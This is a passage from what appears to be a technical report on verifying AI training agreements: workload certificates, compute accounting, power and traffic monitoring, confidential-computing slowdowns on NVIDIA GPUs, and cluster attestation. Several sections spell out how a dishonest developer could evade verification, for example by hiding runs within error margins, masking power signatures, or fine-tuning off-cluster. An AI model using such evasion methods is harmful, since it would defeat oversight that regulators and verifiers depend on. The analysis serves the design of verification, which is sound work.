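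### Certifying every job

An attested data loader is ordinary software, and the prover decides which jobs use it. The prover could train an acceptable model with the loader, receive a genuine certificate for it, and train a forbidden model without the loader.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose a design in which the chips certify every job. It is meant for projects that use thousands of high-end chips over several months. Both the AI chips and the CPUs would need secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software, the layer that controls all other programs. The prover must not be able to disable secure boot without leaving evidence. Many chips currently let their owners turn it off. They suggest that a firmware update could remove this option, but note that earlier attempts by chip vendors had exploitable flaws.

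The approved system software would handle each job as follows:

1. The prover declares, in a fixed format, whether the job is training or inference. It also states which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with the data that moves through the chips. In training, for instance, chips repeatedly combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, which involves the weights.
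3. The software checks whether the model, data and code have the required properties. Alternatively, it signs a log that the verifier can analyze later in a TEE or a trusted cluster.

The signed results form the workload certificate. A prover might try to disguise forbidden data as something harmless, or encode a forbidden model in an innocent-looking output, so the software has to examine activity inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open research problem. A prover might also connect chips that don't follow the protocol, so the certificates have to account for every chip in the cluster.

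GPUs also run climate models and other scientific programs. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish these from training and expected that some chips would have to remain exempt. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other kinds of chip, or classifying it by its code and patterns of data movement. If the verifier exempts any chips, the system cannot verify anything the prover does with them.

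### Four ways to expose a missing certificate

Even if every job produces a certificate, the prover can delete one before the verifier arrives. The working paper describes four ways to detect such a deletion, and a verifier could combine them.

A secure counter on each chip records how many certificates the chip has produced or begun. It uses storage that can only count upward, perhaps by burning tiny fuses that nobody can restore. The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed count. If the count is 212 and the prover hands over 211 certificates, one is missing. The count does not show whether the missing job took a minute or a month, and if the prover reports a chip as destroyed, the verifier cannot check its counter.

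The chip can keep the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. To detect a restart, the verifier can give the chip a secret password when it starts and ask for it back later, or the system software can record how long it has been running. Storing them this way needs no special storage hardware, but a power cut looks the same as a deliberate erasure. Machines in large clusters restart often enough that the verifier would need another way to tell the two apart.

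In compute accounting, each certificate includes the amount of computation the job used. The verifier adds up these amounts and compares the total with what the prover's chips could have done. The difference indicates how large a missing job might be.

Under **offline licensing**, each chip regularly sends out its certificates and reduces its own functions unless it receives a signed confirmation in time. The prover can still withhold a certificate, but then loses the full use of the chip. But whoever issues the confirmations can disable the prover's computers, which a rival state would be reluctant to allow. In one compromise, a few of the prover's own chips issue the confirmations while the verifier watches their communications. The verifier can then see which chips are active but cannot shut them down.

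### A worked example of compute accounting

The basic unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. The calculation is

remainder = (known GPUs × hours) − certified GPU-hours

The numbers in this example are invented. A prover has 10,000 GPUs, and the verifier examines a period of 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 10,000 GPUs × 2,160 hours | 21,600,000 |
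| Certified: main training run | 14,000,000 |
| Certified: smaller training runs | 3,100,000 |
| Certified: inference | 2,800,000 |
| Remainder | 1,700,000 |
| Repairs and idle time, supported by other evidence | 1,100,000 |
| Still unexplained | 600,000 |

The unexplained part is 2.8% of the total, equivalent to 278 GPUs running for the whole period. It might come from a hidden training run, or from inaccurate clocks and incomplete repair logs. If the verifier accepts discrepancies of up to 5%, it has no grounds for an accusation.

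The next table shows the largest job a prover could hide within different margins of error. It assumes each GPU peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that.

| Accepted error | Hidden GPU-hours | GPUs running for 90 days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21,600 | 10 | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 1% | 216,000 | 100 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 5% | 1,080,000 | 500 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
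| 10% | 2,160,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. An error of 1% would therefore be enough to hide a run of that size. Such a run is small by current standards, but the same percentage error hides more computation on a larger cluster. With 100,000 GPUs and an error of 5%, the prover could secretly run 5,000 GPUs for three months, which would meet Baker and colleagues' own definition of large-scale AI development.

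Fine-tuning is much easier to hide. Training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 290 GPU-hours under the same assumptions. This is about 0.001% of the available GPU time in the example, too little for any realistic accounting system to detect.

#### Whether a job needed all its hours

A prover could also inflate the hours of an approved job to cover another one. Baker and colleagues mention code with unnecessary calculations and false claims to have repeated the same work. To check for this, the verifier can estimate how long the declared job should have taken:

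expected GPU-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose the main run in the example trained a model with 400 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. It would need 10 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization, or 8 million at 50%. The certified 14 million GPU-hours imply only 29% utilization.

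The prover may have written inefficient code or used some of the time for something else. According to the working paper, utilization of about 50% is common in training, but it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Raising the assumed utilization from 40% to 50% reduces the expected time by 2 million GPU-hours, which is more than the 5% error margin. If the verifier attributed only 8 million hours to training, an honest but inefficient developer would appear to be hiding 6 million. The paper suggests that the verifier could help such developers reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. The verifier also has to detect changes to a chip's clock speed, since a faster chip does more work per hour.

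#### Evidence from outside the certificates

If the prover rents its chips, the cloud company has separate records of their use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's computation from the number of chips, their active time, peak speed and utilization. They would report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors, backed by billing records. If a developer owns its data center, no independent cloud company has such records.

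Electricity meters could show whether supposedly idle chips were running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. More detailed measurements may help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models training as adding a regular pulse to a facility's power use, about 0.9 times per second in one illustration, which ordinary inference does not produce. But suppressing the fluctuations in a narrow band around that frequency removes the signal without changing the rest of the spectrum. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electrical supply of a single NVIDIA H200 rather than a whole facility.

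*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The prover must later show that its declared jobs account for this traffic. This could expose some jobs too small for compute accounting to detect, if they need outside data or send out their results. A job that generates its own data and stays inside the data center would leave much less traffic to examine.

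### Training on chips the verifier does not know about

Counters, licences and accounting apply only to chips the verifier knows about. Shavit proposes a directory that records the owner of every high-end chip from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at the 14-nanometer scale or below, which he treats as the level needed for efficient AI training. Inspectors could monitor these factories and check a random sample of chips against the directory.

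A directory started now would miss chips already sold. Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of these in 2023, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs that year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes comparing declared clusters with sales records and using satellite images to look for undeclared sites. It also considers sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter, because smelters have the large power supply a secret data center would need.

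A prover could instead spread the work over many smaller sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a cost of roughly $441 million for secretly developing a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. It argues that purchases this large leave financial records that investigators could find, even if the buyer splits them up.

Employees might also report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the verifier, where each could speak privately. If they all attend, a visit doesn't identify the informant. Baker and colleagues caution that a prover might tell very few people about a project and choose them for their loyalty.

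These methods work best against large projects. One person could run the 290 GPU-hour fine-tuning job on a single eight-GPU server in about a day and a half. A prover could take a certified model out of the attested cluster and fine-tune it elsewhere. The new weights would have a different hash, so the prover could not present them under the old certificate, but it could use the altered model privately and continue to show the verifier the original.

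### Positive and negative claims

The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a country's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Baker and colleagues based their framework on this distinction, and it also applies to what an attested data loader can prove.

| Claim | Evidence the verifier needs | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The prover trained this model on this data | A valid chain of certificates from the data to the weights, and approved training code | The code read the data but gave it almost no influence on the weights |
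| The prover trained this model on no other data | Also an acceptable starting point, hashes of all generated data, and confirmation that the code has no other inputs | Reviewers missed a hidden input |
| The prover trained no model on forbidden data | Also every certificate from every known chip, a test of all the data, and a search for unknown chips | The prover ran a small job within the margin of error, or used chips that nobody found |

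The first claim is a positive one, that training used particular data. It would suit a supplier who wants proof that a developer used a licensed dataset, or a regulator that requires certain safety data in training. The verifier doesn't have to know what else the prover did, but should still check the training settings, because a program can read a data record and then exclude it from the loss calculation.

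To establish that no other data trained a particular model, the verifier has to rule out every other way data could have entered that model's training run, but it does not need a list of all the prover's chips. It also needs to confirm that the prover is using the certified model. A certificate for each important output could show which weights produced it.

The third claim concerns everything the prover does, so it depends on evidence far beyond the loader. A dishonest prover will cheat in whichever part of the system is least likely to detect it, so the verifier's overall confidence can be no higher than its confidence in that part. Shavit recommends that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training records to show that the method works, but he acknowledges that this would not prove they had trained no other models.

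A rule's wording can determine whether anyone can enforce it. Baker and colleagues think their methods could cover a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. A developer could break the stricter rule with very little computation. A billion forbidden tokens would make up less than 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

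## How much the protection slows training

If a rule requires a certificate for every job, the developer has to run all its training in protected mode, so any slowdown applies to its whole computing budget. In published results, a training step takes between about 11% longer and more than 80 times as long. The highest figures come from emulating encrypted traffic between GPUs, and measurements on finished hardware are far lower.

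The arithmetic barely slows down, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, ran a range of programs on an H100 with TDX and found that the GPU's computing time was mostly unaffected. But programs slowed drastically when they used unified virtual memory, which moves pages of memory between CPU and GPU on demand, because the system has to encrypt every page it moves.

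### Where the time goes

Yang and colleagues divide a GPU program's running time into four parts:

T = (1 − α) C + L + (1 − β) K + O

Here C is the time spent copying data between CPU and GPU, L the time spent launching operations on the GPU, K the time the GPU spends on those operations, and O everything else, mainly allocating memory. α is the share of copying that overlaps with other work, and β is the share of K that overlaps with launching. Protection increases C, L and O but leaves the computing in K almost unchanged. The model covers a single GPU, so it leaves out the time taken by traffic between GPUs.

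#### Transfers between CPU and GPU

Software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large transfers on NVIDIA's B200. Only one processor core at a time encrypted data for each GPU, so adding threads didn't help.

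The slowdown also depends on the type of memory that holds the data. GPU programs often use pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that protection slowed pinned-memory transfers on the B300, another Blackwell chip, from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary memory, which are normally slower, fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 and became the faster option. An attested data loader should therefore probably use ordinary memory.

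Slow data transfer hardly affects language-model training because text takes up so little space. The batch of 491,520 tokens in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run occupies about 2 megabytes, at four bytes per token, and would take 0.2 milliseconds to send at 10 gigabytes per second. Checkpoints are larger but infrequent. The 96-gigabyte checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight model would take about ten seconds to send from one GPU, or just over a second if eight GPUs each sent an equal share.

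#### Launching work on the GPU

The CPU sends the GPU a stream of commands, and in confidential mode each command travels over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that launching one operation took 15.7 microseconds in this mode, up from 3.45. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, a launch took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean measured a similar increase on the B300 and a smaller one on the H200, a Hopper GPU like the H100. Most of the extra time went into preparing the encryption rather than encrypting.

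A larger batch gives the GPU more work per command, so the delay becomes a smaller share of each step. Programs can also record a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph and replay it with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested graphs with a program that imitates text generation and launches about 181 operations per step. Protection made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. The extra time without a graph averages about 20 microseconds per launch, which supports their advice to treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

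#### Encrypted memory in the virtual machine

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured the slowdown from encrypting the CPU's memory by running Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors. TDX had an overhead of 5.5–10.7% compared with running directly on the machine, and 3–7% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. When the model ran across two processors in one server, the overhead rose to 12–24%. The link between the processors encrypts its traffic, and TDX did not properly support keeping data close to the processor that uses it.

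These inference results probably overstate the effect on GPU training. The CPU read the whole model from encrypted memory in Chrapek and colleagues' tests, but in GPU training the weights normally stay in the GPU's memory while the CPU prepares batches and issues commands. The overhead would mostly affect the data loader, and a developer could reduce it by keeping the loader on one processor.

#### Traffic between GPUs

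GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic in confidential mode. The table shows Asad and Grunseid's measurements on four B200s, with the changes recalculated from the measured speeds.

| Operation | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Writing with the copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
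| Reading with the GPU's computing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.0% |
| Writing with the GPU's computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce (adding up results from all GPUs) | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
| All-to-all (each GPU sends different data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Delay for a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times as long |

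The paper reports a 10% drop in speed for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but its own figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is about 16%. The difference matters because training depends heavily on all-reduce.

Some of the delay has causes other than encryption. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs took an extra 10–15 microseconds on the B300 and 9–13 on the H200, even though the H200 leaves this traffic unencrypted. They attribute the delay to preparation by the GPU's firmware. Confidential mode on Blackwell also turns off multicast, a feature that lets the switch connecting the GPUs add up their results, so the GPUs must add them up themselves.

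#### What grows with the size of the job

| Source of delay | Larger batch on each GPU | Larger model | More GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU transfers | More data to send, but also more arithmetic | Larger checkpoints | Little change, since each GPU has its own encrypted channel |
| Launching operations | Smaller share of each step | More launches if there are more layers, but more work in each | Slower launches on Blackwell |
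| Encrypted CVM memory | More data for the CPU to prepare | Little change while the weights stay on the GPU | Higher cost if the virtual machine spans two processors |
| Gradient exchange between GPUs | Same amount of data, so a smaller share of each step | More data to exchange | More messages in each exchange |

The last row assumes data parallelism, in which every GPU has a copy of the model and trains on different records. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of each layer and then combine their results, so the amount of data they exchange grows with batch size as well as model size.

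### Why exchanging gradients suffers more than arithmetic

In data parallelism, the GPUs have to average their gradients before every update, commonly with a ring all-reduce. Each of n GPUs divides its gradient into n pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that piece and passes the sum on. After n − 1 steps, each GPU holds the complete sum for one piece. Another n − 1 steps distribute the sums to all the GPUs.

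A GPU cannot add numbers to an encrypted piece. At every step, it has to decrypt the piece it receives, check the authentication tag, do the addition, then encrypt the result and create a new tag. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, count the cryptographic operations per GPU as

N = 4k(n − 1)

where k is the number of all-reduces in one training step. The factor of four comes from the two rounds and from the need to process both outgoing and incoming data. Multiplying matrices, by contrast, requires no cryptography as long as the numbers stay inside the GPU.

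Training programs make k large on purpose, because the GPU calculates gradients starting from the model's last layer and can send the finished ones in "buckets" while it works on the rest. In Lee and colleagues' largest model, this kept communication time to at most 2.6% of an unprotected run. Encryption adds overhead to each bucket, so sending gradients this way, which normally saves time, also adds work.

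### The 2025 study of data-parallel training

Lee and colleagues tested two image models (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and four language models (two sizes each of BERT and GPT-2). NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported this kind of training in a single CVM, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs for the GPU and added them to ordinary training.

With two GPUs, a training step took 1.97 to 16.78 times as long as without protection. With four, it took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, the largest model. With eight, those figures rose to 16 and 81.8. ResNet-50 needed five all-reduces per step, while GPT-2 XL needed 142. On four GPUs, each GPU therefore performed 60 cryptographic operations per step for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

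The image models also spent noticeable time on transfers from the CPU. In the two-GPU test, encrypting batches of 1,024 images took 8.6% of ResNet-50's running time.

The main remedy was to send fewer, larger buckets. For GPT-2 XL, raising the bucket limit to 400 megabytes cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 60% longer to encrypt, but total encryption time fell by about 90%. Raising the limit to 800 megabytes cut the number of transfers only to 8 and made each take much longer to encrypt, so the total rose again. Even with the best setting, protection made training take 1.62 times as long on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four.

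Splitting the model's weights among the GPUs, a method called fully sharded data parallelism, did better, adding 21% to the running time on two GPUs. Arranging the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring made training take 1.81 times as long, because the GPUs in the middle had to encrypt and decrypt more than the others.

These figures provide little evidence about the speed of NVIDIA's current chips. Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against a real H100, and the BERT and GPT-2 results differed by an average of only 1.3%. But that test used one GPU, so it couldn't measure the speed of encryption between GPUs, which caused nearly all the slowdown. GPT-2 also trained on one record per GPU at a time, which left very little arithmetic to offset the time spent on communication.

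The B200 measurements suggest how much the encryption method matters. Moving GPT-2 XL's gradients, about 6 gigabytes of data, takes 32 milliseconds at 185 gigabytes per second and 38 milliseconds at 156, an increase of less than a fifth. The study's explanation of why small messages are slow is still useful, since both 2026 benchmarks also showed a fixed delay for small transfers.

### Training on eight protected GPUs

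Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside protected hardware for its customers. They fine-tuned two open models, each with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, trained two in-house models on eight B200s. Both teams switched TDX and GPU confidential mode on and off together, so their results show the combined slowdown.

Verma and Drean report the slowdown as lost throughput, which is a smaller number than the extra time per step. If throughput falls by a fraction ℓ, each step takes a fraction ℓ/(1 − ℓ) longer. The table gives all results as extra time.

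| Training job | GPUs | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 × B200 | 11% |
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 × B200 | 13% |
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 8 × B200 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 × H200 | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 × B300 | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 × B300 | 42% |
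| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 × H200 | 48% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, so it does less arithmetic per step. The CPU still has to issue many of the same commands, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step's time.

At these rates, a training run that would take 90 days without protection would take about 100 days with an 11% slowdown and 114 with 27%. The evidence is thin, because Verma and Drean did one run in each mode and typically measured 80 to 100 steps. The two teams also used different models and training software, so the table can't show which GPU slows down least under protection.

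### Estimating the effect on a training step

Suppose a share s of each unprotected step goes to communication between GPUs, and protection reduces its bandwidth by a fraction b. The same data then takes s/(1 − b) instead of s, so the step grows by

s/(1 − b) − s = s × b/(1 − b)

The B200 all-reduce speeds give b = 0.157, so b/(1 − b) is about 0.186. Training slows by about 1.9% if communication takes up 10% of the step, and by about 7.4% if it takes up 40%. The communication share s includes only the time when the GPU is waiting for data, since communication that overlaps with arithmetic doesn't lengthen the step. If protection slows the overlapping communication so much that it outlasts the arithmetic, the slowdown will be larger than this estimate.

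The formula can also be used to check Asad and Grunseid's explanation that encrypted communication caused their whole training slowdown. Lost all-reduce bandwidth alone could cause the dense model's 13% slowdown only if communication took up about 71% of the unprotected step. With the printed figure of 10% for b, even a program that only communicated would slow by just 11%.

Lost bandwidth alone could not have caused the 24% slowdown with 8-bit numbers at any of the measured rates, so fixed delays or some other overhead must have contributed. Asad and Grunseid suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up a larger share of it. But their unprotected step took longer with 8-bit numbers (14.5 seconds) than with 16-bit ones (13.95 seconds).

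Full fine-tuning took 22% longer in Verma and Drean's tests on H200 GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink. This also suggests that the slowdown has causes other than NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean point to slower launches, CPU–GPU transfers, encrypted CPU memory and coordination between GPUs. If they are right, better software could recover part of the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid classify as a hardware limit.

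### Why inference results are a poor guide

Most earlier measurements concern inference. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of 4–8% on an H100. For training, researchers from Microsoft and Graphcore reported in 2023 that ITX, a protected mode for Graphcore's AI chips, added less than 5% to standard workloads.

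Inference results from 2026 vary more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that throughput on a single GPU fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on the B300. Verma and Drean found that the delay between output tokens grew by as little as 1% with software adapted to confidential mode, and by more than 100% with unadapted software and few simultaneous requests.

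Much of this variation comes from a transfer that language models repeat for every token. The GPU sends the new token back to the CPU, which normally prepares the next step without waiting. In confidential mode, the transfer can force the CPU to wait, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid measured a 34–39% loss from this on a B200. After they moved the transfer to a separate thread, the overhead on a single GPU was typically around 1% or less.

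Unlike inference, training doesn't have to return a token at each step, and it processes a whole batch at once, which spreads the launch delays over more arithmetic. But it also has to exchange gradients between GPUs, which inference never does. A low overhead for a chatbot on one GPU is therefore weak evidence that training on eight will also have a low overhead, and a high one may come from a software problem that training doesn't share.

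### The cost of hashing comes on top

In *PAL*M*, hashing and signing added 5.9% to GPT-2's training time, which excludes the separate slowdown from TDX protection. If the protection adds 13%, the two together add about 20%.

### Beyond one server

Published measurements of protected training appear to stop at eight GPUs in one server, while the largest training runs use many thousands. Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers, but they explain why it is likely to be slow. Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks it, so data must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. Both CPU–GPU transfers use the encrypted path that reached about 10 gigabytes per second.

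Suppose each GPU could otherwise exchange 50 gigabytes per second with other servers. A limit of 10 gigabytes per second would make b equal to 0.8 and b/(1 − b) equal to 4. If a tenth of the unprotected step went to this traffic, the step would take 40% longer, not counting any delay inside the servers. Developers could reduce the slowdown by using larger batches, so that the servers exchange gradients less often. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards use a CVM's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid note that their system does not yet have the hardware and driver support that TDISP needs.

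## Attesting a cluster of many servers

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, has 1,250 servers. Each server can attest to its own software and to the GPUs attached to it. But the prover's claim is about a single model that all the servers trained together, and 1,250 valid attestations are not enough to prove it because they don't show that the servers exchanged results only with one another, or that no other machine took part.

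The verifier therefore also needs evidence about the connections. Authenticated encryption stops the operator from changing data on its way between two devices, and attestation identifies the device at each end. A cluster needs both, because without attestation an unknown machine could send unrecorded data over an encrypted link.

### Which connections the hardware protects

The table shows what each generation of NVIDIA hardware protects, from a single GPU up to many racks.

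| Level | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B100, B200, B300) | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidential virtual machine (CVM) and one GPU | Link encrypted, GPU attested | Link encrypted, GPU attested | Link encrypted, GPU attested, according to NVIDIA |
| GPUs in one server | NVLink unencrypted, each GPU attested | NVLink encrypted, each GPU attested | Same as for the rack |
| A rack joined by NVLink | Racks exist, but their CPUs lack confidential computing | Racks exist, but their CPUs lack confidential computing | NVLink encrypted, whole rack attested, according to NVIDIA |
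| Racks joined by a network | Left to the user's software | Left to the user's software | NVIDIA advertises encryption, but no test is known |

Sources disagree on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that the B100 adds memory encryption, but they could not test the B100 because no cloud company offered it in confidential mode at the time. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* groups Hopper and Blackwell together as hardware for "memory-encrypted AI workloads", but that phrase may refer only to the CVM's memory. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that Blackwell keeps data encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of encrypted paths covers only transfers, commands and NVLink. A verifier should not assume that either generation encrypts GPU memory. The GPU's firewall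 still keeps the host's software out, so memory encryption matters mainly against someone with physical access to the memory.

Chrapek and colleagues conclude that H100s within a server have to communicate through the host to be secure, because nothing protects NVLink. Verma and Drean nevertheless trained on eight H200s in confidential mode with unencrypted NVLink traffic. A verifier who accepts this setup has to trust the wiring inside the server. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid trained on eight B200s with this encryption and measured its speed, but did not audit its security.

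Racks can be harder to attest. The Blackwell NVL72, which NVIDIA says underpins many of today's largest AI deployments, uses NVIDIA's Grace CPU, as does an earlier Hopper rack, the GH200 NVL32. In a comparison of Grace with its successor, Vera, NVIDIA lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. GPU confidential mode depends on a CVM, so a Grace-based rack apparently cannot produce the attestations a verifier needs, although Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can do so in a server with Intel or AMD processors. Many of the largest existing clusters may therefore need different hardware before anyone can attest them.

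The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA presents it as the first TEE to span a rack. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026 and that it encrypts every connection among these chips. The rack has 18 trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, so the verifier would treat 18 computers as one. Vera is an Arm processor, so the verifier would also need procedures and reference values for a kind of CVM other than Intel's or AMD's.

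NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. HotHardware reported in August 2026, in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, that Vera Rubin had begun to ship. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. None of this shows that a customer can already run a whole rack in confidential mode, and no independent test of such a rack appears to be public.

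### Traffic between racks

Racks exchange data over InfiniBand or Ethernet. On Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA leaves the network between applications outside the trust boundary and tells developers to set up their own secure channels. Chrapek and colleagues suggest IPsec, a standard way to encrypt network traffic, but cite an overhead of up to 90%. They also cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between machines with confidential GPUs, compared with 40 for ordinary ones, because the data has to pass through the CPUs.

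Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second on Vera Rubin. This matches the speed NVIDIA gives for BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles networking and security. The GPUs' main network cards provide 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU, or 6.4 terabits per second for the four GPUs in a tray. If only one BlueField-4 in each tray encrypts traffic, it could cover at most an eighth of that.

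The encryption keys would also have to stay inside the attested programs at each end, because the operator of a training cluster may be the prover. Tech Edition mentions the feature alongside tools for separating a cloud company's customers from one another, and a network operator might manage the keys for that purpose.

At a conference in June 2026, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA presented what they call a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing. No measurements of training with it are known.

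### Composite attestation

NVIDIA uses the term composite attestation for checking evidence from a CPU and its GPUs together. A program in the CVM collects the CPU's quote and the GPUs' reports and sends them to a key broker, a service that holds secrets. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with reference values and queries NVIDIA's or Intel's own service where necessary. If everything matches, the broker gives the program a token, which the program exchanges for a decryption key.

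NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes this process as a way to run inference on someone else's servers. The model's owner keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine that has proved what software it runs.

In NVIDIA's example, the model's owner wants to keep the key from the operator, but the prover in a training run might willingly give it to a machine that the verifier doesn't know about. Withholding the key to the training data would also achieve nothing, because the prover already has the data. The broker should instead release a secret that allows a server to take part in the run. It has to create this secret inside a TEE, where the prover cannot copy it, and the verifier needs a reference value for the broker's code.

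The CPU's quote should also identify the GPUs. For a server with eight GPUs, the CVM could set

REPORTDATA = H(nonce ∘ K ∘ G₁ ∘ G₂ ∘ … ∘ G₈)

where K is a new public key for the server and G₁ to G₈ are the GPUs' reports. Without such a link, the prover could combine a quote from one machine with GPU reports from another. The CVM must obtain each report over the encrypted session that it uses to send work to that GPU, or the prover could forward the request to a different GPU.

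Binding separate components together becomes harder as their number grows. Nertney and Gilson say that attestation of a Vera Rubin rack has to cover dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. They list binding among the challenges NVIDIA has encountered, because a poor binding lets an attacker substitute a component or relay another component's evidence. They also list inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

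### How a server could join the cluster

No published system is known to attest training data across a large cluster, but existing parts suggest a protocol for doing so. The protocol needs a coordinator, a measured program that runs in its own CVM and acts as the key broker.

1. The verifier attests the coordinator and records the public key that the coordinator has created for the run.
2. A new server and the coordinator send each other nonces, and each checks the other's attestation. The coordinator learns what software and GPUs the server has, and the server confirms that it is joining the right run.
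3. The coordinator adds the server's chip identities, measurements and public key to a membership list. It numbers the list and signs it.
4. The coordinator sends the list and the run's secrets to the members only. Members refuse connections from any machine that is not on the list.
5. Each server includes the hash of the current list in its attestations, along with its data record and the hash of its weights.

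With a coordinator, the 1,250 servers need only 1,250 checks, rather than one for each of the 780,625 pairs of servers. The servers can then use the public keys on the list to agree on a separate encryption key for each connection. A single shared key would be simpler, but anyone who extracted it from one server could impersonate all the others.

The verifier could check all the evidence itself, or 1,250 CPU quotes and 10,000 GPU reports each time the whole cluster attests. If the cluster attested at all 720 checkpoints in the earlier example of a 90-day run, the CPUs alone would produce 900,000 quotes. The verifier would probably let the coordinator do the routine checks and examine only a random sample itself. The whole proof would then depend on the coordinator's code, which should be short enough for the verifier to review thoroughly.

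### Combining the hashes

Each server normally reads its own share of the corpus. The verifier can multiply the servers' multiset hashes, just as it multiplies those of successive segments of a run:

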